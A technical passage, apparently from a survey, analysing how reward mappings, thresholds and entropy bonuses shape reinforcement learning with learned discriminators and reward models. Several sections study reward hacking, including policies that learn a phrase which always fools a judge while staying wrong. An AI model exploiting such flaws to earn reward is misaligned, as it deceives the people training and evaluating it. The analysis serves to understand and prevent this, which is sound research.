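The discriminator correctly classifies the backward move as one the expert never makes, but the lowest possible reward is 0. With the usual discount of 1% per step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, because the detour collects the reward for the first move twice.

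AIRL's mapping can produce both positive and negative rewards, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that it still has the first of these problems early in training. The discriminator can easily recognise the policy's behaviour at that stage, so most rewards are negative and the policy learns to end the episode.

These biases can also make a method look better than it is. A constant reward of +1 per step encourages a walking robot to stay upright, whatever the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that the negative mapping can produce good results on tasks that reward speed, even with no expert demonstrations.

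Their remedy, Discriminator-Actor-Critic, treats the end of an episode as one more state for the discriminator to score. After the last step, the robot enters an *absorbing state* that it never leaves. The return from the final step becomes

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}}$$

where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for the last step, $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the learned reward for the absorbing state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Standard GAIL implicitly sets $r_{\text{abs}}$ to zero. Now, if the policy falls far more often than the expert, the discriminator can give the absorbing state a low score, and falling no longer pays. The cost is extra engineering. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), it turns a task of finite length into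 an infinite one, and each environment needs a wrapper that adds the new state.

Orsini and colleagues tested the absorbing state on five tasks in which better behaviour produces longer episodes. The all-positive mapping, $-\log(1-D)$, did much better than the others without the absorbing state, but this advantage disappeared when the state was added, which suggests that much of the apparent imitation came from the reward's sign. With the absorbing state, AIRL's mapping was best on all the tasks with demonstrations from a trained policy, and $\log D$ was only slightly behind. On tasks with human demonstrations, $-\log(1-D)$ was best.

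Most language model training avoids this problem by giving each answer one reward at the end. The problem could return if a discriminator scored each sentence or reasoning step and the training code added up the scores. All-positive scores would then favour long answers, and all-negative scores would favour short ones.

### Large rewards and discriminator errors

The logit has no upper or lower limit. It rises from 3.9 at $D = 0.98$ to 4.6 at $D = 0.99$, so a change of 0.01 in the discriminator's output changes the reward by 0.7. Near $D = 0.5$, the same change moves the reward by only 0.04. A discriminator is unlikely to be accurate to the second decimal place, so much of the variation in extreme rewards may be noise, which would make the policy's updates noisy too.

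*Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) analysed this effect before adversarial rewards became common for language models. Its discriminators were classifiers trained alongside the policy. In one task, the policy moved a small window around an image, and the classifier had to identify the digit from what the window had shown. The policy's reward depended on the probability the classifier assigned to the correct digit.

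Let $p$ be the probability a perfect classifier would give, and $p + \delta$ the probability the real one gives. If the error $\delta$ averages zero, then using the probability itself as the reward introduces no bias, and the variance of the reward's error is simply the variance of $\delta$. With a logarithm, Li and colleagues derived approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}{2p^2}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\delta)}{p^2} + \frac{\text{Var}(\delta^2)}{4p^4}$$

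Errors in the discriminator's output $p$ have a larger effect on the logarithmic reward, $\log p$, as $p$ approaches zero. If $p$ has a typical error of 0.05, the logarithmic reward has a typical error of about 0.5 at $p = 0.1$ and about 0.06 at $p = 0.9$. Some of this difference is due to scale, since a logarithm also stretches the real differences between low outputs. But even relative to the gap in reward between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, the error at the low end is about 23% for the logarithm and 6% for the plain probability. At the high end, the logarithm is more precise. Low probabilities are typical of early training, when neither model performs well.

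Li and colleagues proposed a *clipped linear* reward, $\max(p + \delta - p_0,\, 0)$, where $p_0$ is the probability of guessing correctly by chance. They compared it with a clipped logarithm and a yes-or-no reward for a correct classification. Models trained with the clipped linear reward learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy on digit recognition and a robotic counting task. The advantage was larger on a task with 128 classes, where probabilities start close to zero.

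Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the learning classifier with one they had already trained, and all three rewards then worked about equally well. The linear reward's advantage therefore seems to come from being less sensitive to a bad classifier's errors. Each result is based on three random seeds, and none of the tasks involved language models. The analysis also assumes that the classifier's errors average zero, which stops being true once the policy learns to produce outputs that the classifier overrates.

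### What GRPO removes and what it keeps

Adding the same constant to every reward in a group doesn't change GRPO's advantages. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change them either, provided they are divided by the standard deviation, as is usual. When an answer gets a single reward at its end, it therefore doesn't matter that $\log D$ is always negative and $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive.

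The curvature of the mapping survives. Here are the advantages for a group of four answers, with the standard deviation computed by dividing by four:

| Reward | $D=0.2$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.8$ | $D=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | −0.99 | −0.55 | −0.11 | +1.65 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | −0.80 | −0.62 | −0.28 | +1.70 |
| $\log D$ | −1.58 | −0.10 | +0.66 | +1.02 |
| $-x e^x$ | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
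| $D$ | −1.40 | −0.41 | +0.58 | +1.24 |

The answer with $D = 0.8$ becomes more likely under $D$ and $\log D$, but less likely under $x$ and $-\log(1-D)$. Because $x$ and $-\log(1-D)$ have no upper limit, they give the top answer a reward so large that the average reward exceeds that of the $D = 0.8$ answer. $\log D$ mainly penalizes the worst answer. FAIRL's mapping penalizes the answer that most resembles a reference.

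The division also limits the effect of one extreme reward, since no advantage in a group of $G$ answers can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. An outlier can still shrink the differences among the other answers' advantages. If a group contains only two distinct scores, all increasing mappings give the same advantages, so the choice of mapping matters most when scores are spread out.

Without the division, the size of the reward matters again. *Right in the Right Way* trained with groups of eight answers and, following other recent work, left out the division, so an unbounded reward would have led to unbounded advantages.

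### The case for using the probability itself

*Right in the Right Way* multiplies the mapped score by 1 if a verifier accepts the answer and by 0 if it does not. The mapping therefore must not make a correct answer worse than a wrong one. If the mapping were the logit, a correct answer with $D = 0.2$ would earn −1.39 while a wrong answer earned 0. Such cases would not be rare, because the average logit under a perfect discriminator is minus a KL divergence, which is never positive. A policy whose style differed from the references could raise its reward by getting fewer answers right.

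The second demand is that the reward be bounded, which keeps the noise in updates down and stops the discriminator's score from overwhelming the verifier's. The paper compares four mappings:

| Reward | Average never negative? | Bounded? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | no | no | Reverse KL |
| $\text{softplus}(x)$ | yes | no | One-sided Jensen–Shannon |
| $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ | yes | no | Squared Hellinger |
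| $D$ | yes | yes | Vincze–Le Cam |

Only $D$ passes both tests. It is also the simplest, and Bou and colleagues use it too, without a verifier.

This is a good argument against the logit when a verifier multiplies the score, but a weaker one for $D$ in particular, because many other functions, such as $D^2$, are also positive and bounded. *Right in the Right Way* used $D$ in all its experiments, so it doesn't measure how much the choice matters.

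When the discriminator is too good, using $D$ as the reward can make the differences between answers very small. If it gives one answer 0.001 and another 0.01, their rewards differ by only 0.009, although the second score is ten times the first. With $\log D$ as the reward, they would differ by 2.3. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards would restore the difference, but *Right in the Right Way* removes that step. The paper instead limits the problem by updating the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80%.

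### A mapping found by search

Chirra and colleagues stopped deriving mappings from divergences and searched for one that worked. They started with the mappings from AIRL, GAIL and FAIRL, together with $\log D$. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, saw pairs of these functions with their results and wrote new ones as short programs. For each candidate, the researchers trained a policy on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders and measured how far its behaviour was from the expert's. The best candidates became the parents of the next generation. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

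$$r(x) = 0.5 \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)\cdot(\tanh(x) + 1)$$

The resulting method is called DAIL (discovered adversarial imitation learning). Its reward is $D$ multiplied by a steeper version of itself, because $0.5(\tanh(x)+1)$ equals $\text{sigmoid}(2x)$ and $\text{sigmoid}(x)$ is $D$. The reward lies between 0 and 1. At $D = 0.2$, 0.5 and 0.8 it equals 0.01, 0.25 and 0.75, so it is much lower than $D$ for poor behaviour and almost as high as $D$ for good behaviour.

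On Space Invaders, DAIL brought the policy's behaviour 20% closer to the expert's than GAIL did, and raised the game score by 12.5%. The search used this game, so results elsewhere are more informative. On two other simplified games, DAIL beat all four starting mappings on every summary measure. On five simulated robotics tasks, it beat them on most measures, though AIRL had a slightly higher median. DAIL also beat GAIL on Space Invaders with another policy-gradient method in place of PPO, the algorithm used in the search.

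The advantage over GAIL depended on how the researchers *regularised* the discriminator, that is, on what they did to keep it from fitting its training examples too closely. These are average scores on the three games, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert:

| Discriminator regularisation | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
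| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The search had used the gradient penalty. DAIL won in three of the five settings, and GAIL varied much more from one to another.

DAIL's reward function may help because it gives almost no reward for near-random behaviour, while GAIL's still gives some. Chirra and colleagues looked at the logits of the behaviour that policies produced during training. Many lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they identified with nearly random behaviour. DAIL's reward is close to zero below about −1.8 and rises between −1 and 0, where there is something to learn. At $x = -2$, GAIL's reward is 0.13, or 18% of its reward for behaviour that matches the expert ($x = 0$), while DAIL's is less than 1% of its own reward at $x = 0$.

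An ablation supports the explanation. The researchers trained separate policies using each of the discovered function's two factors as the reward. The reward at $x = -1.8$ is 28% of the reward at $x = 0$ for $\text{sigmoid}(x)$, 5% for $0.5(\tanh(x)+1)$, and 1.5% for the full function. On Space Invaders, the full function performed best and $\text{sigmoid}(x)$ worst. All three functions lie between 0 and 1, so boundedness alone cannot explain DAIL's results.

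The worst of the three, $\text{sigmoid}(x)$, is the plain probability that *Right in the Right Way* recommends. The two findings may not conflict. In a game, small rewards for poor behaviour add up over hundreds of steps. In *Right in the Right Way*, the verifier already reduces the reward for wrong answers to zero, and GRPO subtracts the average reward of the remaining answers. For the group of four answers in the GRPO table above, DAIL's function would give advantages of −1.26, −0.65, +0.64 and +1.27, fairly close to those for $D$. Chirra and colleagues did not test language models, so it is unclear whether their function would improve on $D$ for them.

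The discovered function doesn't correspond to any valid divergence, so training with it has no theoretical guarantee of converging to the expert's behaviour. It may also suit only discriminators whose logits fall in a similar range. Still, a second search on Space Invaders found functions of much the same shape, and the same function finished among the top five in a search on a different game.

### Preference reward models

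A reward model trained on preferences produces a score $r$ that has no upper or lower limit and whose level is arbitrary. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, turn it into a bounded reward by subtracting the score of a reference answer and applying a sigmoid:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \text{sigmoid}(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

PAR ("preference as reward") uses the sigmoid of $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ as the reward, where $r$ is the score of the policy's answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer from the starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference answer. *Right in the Right Way* converts its logit to a probability in the same way.

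Subtracting the reference score, or *centring*, puts the sigmoid's steepest part where the policy starts. If two answers score 6 and 7, an uncentred sigmoid gives them nearly equal rewards of 0.998 and 0.999. With a reference score of 6, the centred rewards are 0.50 and 0.73. In PAR's experiments, centred versions of several S-shaped functions consistently beat uncentred ones, and a single reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

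The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO. A larger language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, with an adjustment for length. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% |
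| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score failed completely. The reward kept rising while the answers became incoherent or stopped addressing the question. Clipping failed just as badly. It also limits the reward at any given moment, but its limits are relative to a running average, so they can rise along with the scores. The logarithm of the sigmoid has a fixed upper limit but no lower one, and the model trained with it did slightly worse than the starting model.

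Fu, Zhao and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to the *critic*, the extra network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make its predictions unstable, and the errors pass into the advantages. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the future reward the critic has to predict, but at the discount factor they used, 0.999, the limit is one million. That is too loose to be much help in practice, so the support for their explanation comes from the experiments.

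PAR's effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% during GRPO training on the raw reward, while with PAR it ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw reward, at about 84% against 81% with PAR.

A second reason to flatten the top of the scale applies with or without a critic. The reward model's predicted probability of beating the reference answer tracked the larger model's verdicts up to about 0.8, but above that, higher predictions no longer reliably meant better answers. A sigmoid adds little reward for raising the score in this region, whereas a raw score rewards a rise from 5 to 6 as much as one from 0 to 1. The sigmoid still leaves some incentive to raise the score, and when every answer in a group scores near the top, GRPO can magnify small differences again because it divides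 by the group's standard deviation.

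## What happens when the output is cut at a threshold?

A reward mapping can also discard most of the discriminator's output. The designer picks a cut-off $\tau$ and gives every output above it the same reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Cutting $D$ at 0.8 gives the same reward as cutting the logit at 1.39, so it no longer matters which one is used. Like the smooth bounded mappings, a threshold limits what the policy can gain from an extreme score, but it is stricter, because raising $D$ from 0.9 to 0.99 does not change the reward. The reward is also 0 or 1, like a verifiable reward, so code written for RLVR works unchanged.

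Cutting the output at a threshold can cause two kinds of error. A false positive is a bad output that scores above the threshold, and a false negative is a good output that scores below it. Raising the threshold can only take rewards away, so the false-positive rate (FPR) falls or stays the same, and the false-negative rate rises or stays the same. Unless every good output scores higher than every bad one, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

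*Youden's J* is the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of good outputs that earn the reward) minus the FPR. A perfect reward has $J = 1$. If $J = 0$, good and bad outputs earn the reward equally often, and if $J$ is negative, bad outputs earn it more often.

### Why the sign of J matters

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) showed that the sign of $J$ determines whether GRPO makes a policy better or worse, assuming that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. All correct answers then have the same chance of passing, the TPR, and all wrong answers have another, the FPR.

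Suppose that a share $a$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are correct. The average reward and its standard deviation are

$$q = a\,\text{TPR} + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

In a large group under GRPO, a correct answer has an average advantage of $(\text{TPR} - q)/\sigma$, and a wrong answer has $(\text{FPR} - q)/\sigma$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the *advantage gap*:

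$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

To see how accuracy changes over time, Rad and colleagues treated the policy as a choice between a correct and a wrong answer, controlled by a single logit. The average policy-gradient update to that logit is $a(1-a)$ times the advantage gap. A small change in the logit changes the accuracy by another factor of $a(1-a)$, so with learning rate $\eta$,

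$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[a(1-a)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. Accuracy climbs towards 1 if $J$ is positive, drifts at random if $J$ is zero, and falls towards 0 if $J$ is negative. If there are several different correct and wrong answers, accuracy changes at a different speed but in the same direction.

In this model, a noisy reward with positive $J$ slows training without changing where it ends. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect reward. That holds at 50% accuracy with equal error rates, but noise also changes $\sigma$, so at 10% accuracy a reward with the same $J$ (a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.25) makes learning about three times slower.

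### Comparing three cut-offs

The table compares three cut-offs on the same discriminator for a policy that writes eight answers to each prompt and is correct 10% of the time. The true- and false-positive rates are invented, and the other columns follow from them.

| Cut-off | TPR | FPR | $J$ | Rewarded answers that are correct | Advantage gap $J/\sigma$ | Groups with no reward at all | Average gap in groups of eight |
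|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 26% | 1.35 | 3% | 1.24 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 64% | 2.27 | 34% | 1.70 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 82% | 1.81 | 67% | 0.97 |

The low cut-off has a much higher $J$ than the high one, but a smaller advantage gap. This is because GRPO divides by the variation in reward, and false positives cause much of that variation when most answers are wrong. At the low cut-off, about three in four rewarded answers are wrong.

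The formula $J/\sigma$ assumes very large groups. In a group of eight, a high cut-off often gives every answer a reward of 0, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The last column accounts for this. GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation $s$, and repeating the algebra with $s$ gives an average gap of $J\,\mathbb{E}[s]/\sigma^2$, where tied groups contribute zero. The high cut-off then ranks last. Larger groups would help. With 64 answers per prompt, only 4% of groups would have no reward, but generating the answers would take eight times as much compute.

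The best cut-off also changes as the policy improves. If accuracy reached 90% and the error rates stayed the same, the gaps $J/\sigma$ would be 2.04, 1.68 and 0.81 for the low, middle and high cut-offs, making the low one best. Most answers would then be correct, so false negatives would cause most of the noise. In groups of eight, the low and middle cut-offs would tie at about 1.49.

### An experiment with random errors

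Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers flipped some verdicts at random to set the error rates. They trained the model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with eight programs per problem and no KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

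| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matched the sign of $J$. Even a slightly negative $J$ nearly eliminated correct answers, while a reward that rejected 70% of correct programs still helped. The experiment provides less evidence about whether noise affects the final result, because it stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind.

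At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast the last errors disappear in their model, but those rates imply the opposite. With no false negatives, the error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time. With some false negatives, it shrinks only as $1/t$, so errors should disappear faster in the false-positive condition near the end of training.

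The advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, offers a better explanation. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, the averages are 0.75 and 0.60. For any fixed positive $J$, false positives shrink the gap more than false negatives do when accuracy is below 50%, and less when it is above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment never got near 50%, so the result may not carry over to a policy that already solves most of its problems.

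### Correcting for the error rates

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) proved that the same kind of random error lowers the accuracy at which training settles. The two results are compatible because the paper's analysis includes a KL penalty. The policy stops improving when the expected gain in reward from a further change no longer exceeds the added penalty for moving away from the starting model. Noise reduces that gain, so the policy stops closer to the starting model.

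How much earlier depends on the penalty's strength, $\beta$. If a policy starts at 10% accuracy and the reward has the middle cut-off's rates from the example above, the formula in *Noise-corrected GRPO* gives a final accuracy of about 70% with $\beta = 0.5$, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect reward. With $\beta = 0.2$, both rewards give more than 99.9%.

If the error rates are known, designers can correct for them. The average noisy reward is FPR for a wrong answer and FPR + $J$ for a correct one, so

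$$\frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

has the same average as the true reward. This is a standard correction in supervised learning with mislabelled data. Ordinary GRPO would cancel it, since shifting or rescaling a group's rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. To have an effect, a correction must change the size of the advantages themselves.

El Mansouri and colleagues treated the outputs of existing reward models as yes-or-no rewards and estimated their error rates. They used these estimates to correct the updates in GRPO and in a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Accuracy was up to 6.7 percentage points higher in mathematics and up to 1.5 points higher in coding than with the same reward models uncorrected.

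Weakening the KL penalty and taking larger steps might achieve some of this gain. In the variant without the division, these changes are equivalent to dividing the advantages by $J$ if the error rates are the same for every prompt. In tests with artificial noise, one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, finished above its noise-free result, so the correction seems to do something besides removing noise. No correction of this kind can help when $J$ is zero, since the reward then contains no information about correctness.

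### Cut-offs in practice

Robotics researchers often choose high cut-offs. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, trained a robot arm to insert pegs, memory modules and other computer parts. Each task had its own success classifier, which scored images from cameras on the robot's wrist, and the robot received a reward of 1 when the score exceeded 0.85. Each classifier's training set included about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. Many of the failures were deliberately close to success, such as a half-inserted part or a module touching the wrong slot.

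The trained robot succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials on the four tasks, so a cut-off of 0.85 can work, but Johannsmeier and Narang did not compare it with other values. A human operator also corrected the robot throughout training, and the near-miss images may have done as much as the cut-off to prevent false positives.

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that watched videos of a robot's attempts, and counted an attempt as a success only if the judge's probability of "yes" was above 0.8. When simply asked whether each attempt had succeeded, the judge accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures in a hand-labelled sample, which gives a TPR of 0.68, an FPR of 0.44 and a $J$ of 0.24. The cut-off greatly reduced the false positives.

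The sample's 40 labeled attempts are too few to establish even the sign of $J$, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.54.

A strict cut-off did little harm for Guo and colleagues because they used the reward to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. A learned video simulator generated 500 attempts per task, and wrongly rejecting a success only meant having one fewer example. Over two rounds, the robot's average success rate rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% for fine-tuning on successful real attempts alone. In GRPO, a wrongly rejected answer gets a negative advantage whenever another answer in its group passes, which trains the model away from a correct answer.

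Designers can also calculate a cut-off from data. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained game-playing agents to follow written instructions. A vision-language model scored how closely an agent's recent behaviour matched the current instruction. The raw scores worked poorly as a reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, agents that were supposed to fetch a key were rewarded for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, a simple navigation environment, agents with this extra reward scored 12.4 or 19.4, depending on the scoring method, while an agent without it scored 24.9.

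Their remedy used *conformal prediction*, a method for setting cut-offs with a statistical guarantee. The designer collects examples of genuine success, scores them and places the cut-off so that a chosen share pass. With 200 examples and a target of 90%, the cut-off is roughly the 20th-lowest score. A new success should then pass at least 90% of the time if it resembles the examples. The guarantee covers only false negatives. It does not limit how many failures pass, because that depends on how failures score and the examples include none.

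An agent that crossed the cut-off received a reward of 1, but only once per instruction. Earlier methods kept giving graded rewards above a cut-off until the total reached a cap, so an agent could gain repeatedly from the same mistake. The new reward raised the Minigrid scores to 31.2 and 29.7. It made little difference in Montezuma's Revenge and gave small gains in Crafter, a survival game. The experiment changed the cut-off and the reward rule together, so the results don't show how much each one mattered. An exploration bonus with no vision-language model scored far higher in Minigrid, at 55.5.

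Huang and colleagues also concluded that false positives are worse than false negatives. They compared an artificial reward that omitted a given percentage of the genuine rewards with one that kept them all but added small one-time rewards at the same percentage of map locations. The added rewards did more damage than the omissions. But the comparison is uneven, because a map has many more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage probably produced many more false positives than false negatives.

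A cut-off can also be too high for a model to learn from. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to work out a simulated user's taste in films by asking the user to compare pairs of them. The model estimated the user's preferences as a list of numbers and earned a reward of 1 when the estimate's similarity to the true preferences exceeded a cut-off.

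| Cut-off | Score after PPO training |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.3 |
| 0.88 | 42.0 |
| 0.90 | 33.7 |
| 0.95 | 4.3 |

Zou and colleagues report that with a similarity cut-off of 0.95, rewards were too rare for PPO to learn from, while with cut-offs below 0.80, almost every estimate was rewarded. They measured similarity to the true answer, so there were no discriminator errors and the cut-off affected only how often rewards were given. The final score appears to use the same cut-off as the reward, so some of the decline in that score reflects a harder test.

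### What a threshold discards

A thresholded reward is the same for every output that passes, so it doesn't train the policy to improve those outputs further. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* with a model that draws a box around an object in a photograph. The natural reward is the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover. With a cut-off of 0.5, a loose box that scores 0.55 gets the same reward as a nearly perfect one that scores 0.95. The researchers report that a policy trained with one cut-off can do well at that level but remain poor at stricter ones.

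An alternative to a single cut-off is to use every cut-off at once. A score of 0.6 passes all cut-offs below 0.6 and fails the rest, so a graded reward between 0 and 1 is the average of the thresholded rewards over all cut-offs. Using $D$ itself as the reward is the same, on average, as drawing a new random cut-off for each output. Tail-likelihood training (TailRL) instead maximises the average *logarithm* of the probability of passing, which gives more weight to cut-offs the policy rarely passes.

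In practice, the outputs that pass a given cut-off split the credit for it equally. Suppose four boxes score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. All four split the credit for the first 0.2, the top three split the next 0.2, the top two split the next 0.2, and the best box gets the last 0.3 alone. The totals are 0.05, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.52. Subtracting the average gives advantages of −0.18, −0.11, −0.01 and +0.29, so training favours only the best box. A single cut-off of 0.5 would have favoured the top two equally.

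With 16 boxes per image, TailRL produced more accurate boxes than GRPO did with 1,024. GRPO used the graded score in this comparison, so the result shows the benefit of emphasising rare high scores more than the harm done by a threshold.

It also depends on a reliable score. The reward was computed from the correct box, so a box that scored 0.95 really was better than one that scored 0.55. A discriminator's ranking of its highest-scoring outputs, however, may be mostly error. In the PAR experiments on preference reward models, predicted win probabilities above about 0.8 no longer reliably rose with answer quality, so a cut-off there would have discarded little useful information. TailRL would be risky with such a score because it gives most weight to rare, very high scores, where overrated outputs would appear.

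When a task has only two outcomes, such as a memory module being seated or not, ranking the successful attempts has little value. Ranking the attempts below the cut-off may still be useful, since it can guide a policy that has not yet succeeded.

### When the discriminator keeps learning

A fixed threshold suits a discriminator that doesn't change during training. Johannsmeier and Narang froze their classifiers before training the robot, so a score of 0.85 meant the same thing throughout. An adversarial discriminator's scores drift towards 1/2 as the policy comes to resemble the references, so the meaning of a given score changes during training.

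For a question with one right answer, a perfect discriminator gives that answer a score of $1/(1+a)$, as derived earlier, where $a$ is the policy's accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.8, the right answer passes only while accuracy is below 25%. Above 25%, every answer gets a reward of 0, so the reward no longer pushes the policy to improve. A cut-off of 0.85 lowers this limit to about 18%.

A cut-off of 0.5 would avoid the stall but leave a very small margin. At 95% accuracy, the right answer scores 0.513, so a slight error in the discriminator could push it below the cut-off. When several answers are acceptable, this cut-off also rejects any correct answer that the policy gives more often than the references do, such as 3 × (4 × 2) in the earlier example of making 24.

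The designer could instead reward the top quarter of each batch, so that the cutoff moves as the scores drift. But this would reward some answers even when every answer in the batch was wrong.

### Errors that are not random

The analysis of $J$ assumes that false positives occur at random among wrong answers. A frozen discriminator with a fixed cut-off violates this assumption because it always gives the same verdict on the same answer to the same prompt. If it reliably passes some kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce that kind. El Mansouri and colleagues mention judges that accept wrong solutions because the solutions contain a phrase such as "Let's solve this step by step."

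Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are correct and pass 80% of the time. Another 89% are ordinary wrong answers, which pass 4% of the time, and the last 1% are wrong answers containing a phrase that always passes. The overall FPR is 5% and $J$ is 0.75, the same as for the middle cut-off in the earlier table, so measuring $J$ before training would not reveal the problem with the phrase. In a large group, the average advantage is 2.6 for an answer with the phrase and 2.0 for a correct one. Accuracy may rise at first, but the policy that earns the most reward uses the phrase every time and is always wrong. As the phrase spreads, the FPR rises, and $J$ reaches zero when about 79% of wrong answers contain it.

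Raising the cut-off doesn't solve this. If answers with the phrase score 0.99, they still pass a cut-off of 0.95, but fewer correct answers do. If the pass rate for correct answers fell from 80% to 40%, answers with the phrase would have a larger advantage.

Huang and colleagues added a partial defence to their one-time reward. From each reward, they subtracted the fraction of the time that the previous policy's behaviour had passed for the same instruction, so a reward that had fired 40% of the time fell from 1 to 0.6. This reduces the reward for common false positives, but it reduces the reward for common successes just as much. With one of the two scoring methods, the subtraction raised the Minigrid score from 31.2 to 37.5 and lowered the Crafter score from 10.7 to 8.0. Lowering the score of the misleading phrase itself would require retraining the discriminator on wrong answers that contain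 the phrase.

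## What does entropy regularisation do when the reward is learned?

*Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus for randomness to the training objective, which discourages a policy from always giving the same kind of answer, such as one with a phrase that fools the discriminator. For a single prompt, the *entropy* of a policy $\pi$ is

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

It is zero when the policy always gives the same answer, and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when the policy chooses evenly among $n$ answers. The regularised objective is the average reward plus the bonus:

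$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(\pi)$$

where the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards*, find the best policy by rewriting this objective as a KL divergence. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)/\alpha}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \alpha\log\pi^*(y) + \alpha\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives

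$$J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the KL divergence depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. In a task with many steps, the exponent also includes expected future reward and entropy.

Suppose a discriminator gives 1.0 to an exploit (a worthless answer that it overrates), 0.9 to a good answer and 0.1 to a poor one. The best policies for different values of $\alpha$ are:

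| $\alpha$ | Exploit | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bonus) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 0.43 | 52% | 41% | 6% |
| 1 | 43% | 39% | 18% |
| Very large | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The entropy bonus spreads probability across the two top answers, which is much better than always producing the exploit. But it can't correct the discriminator's ranking, so the exploit is always at least as likely as the good answer. The good answer's probability stays below about 41% for every $\alpha$, because a larger bonus also makes the poor answer more common.

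Only the ratio $r/\alpha$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\alpha$. GRPO changes this ratio from one prompt to the next because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If three answers score 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92, the division turns each gap of 0.01 into about 1.2. The same entropy bonus then does much less to keep probability spread across the three answers, even though the differences in score may be pure discriminator error.

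### Entropy inside the AIRL reward

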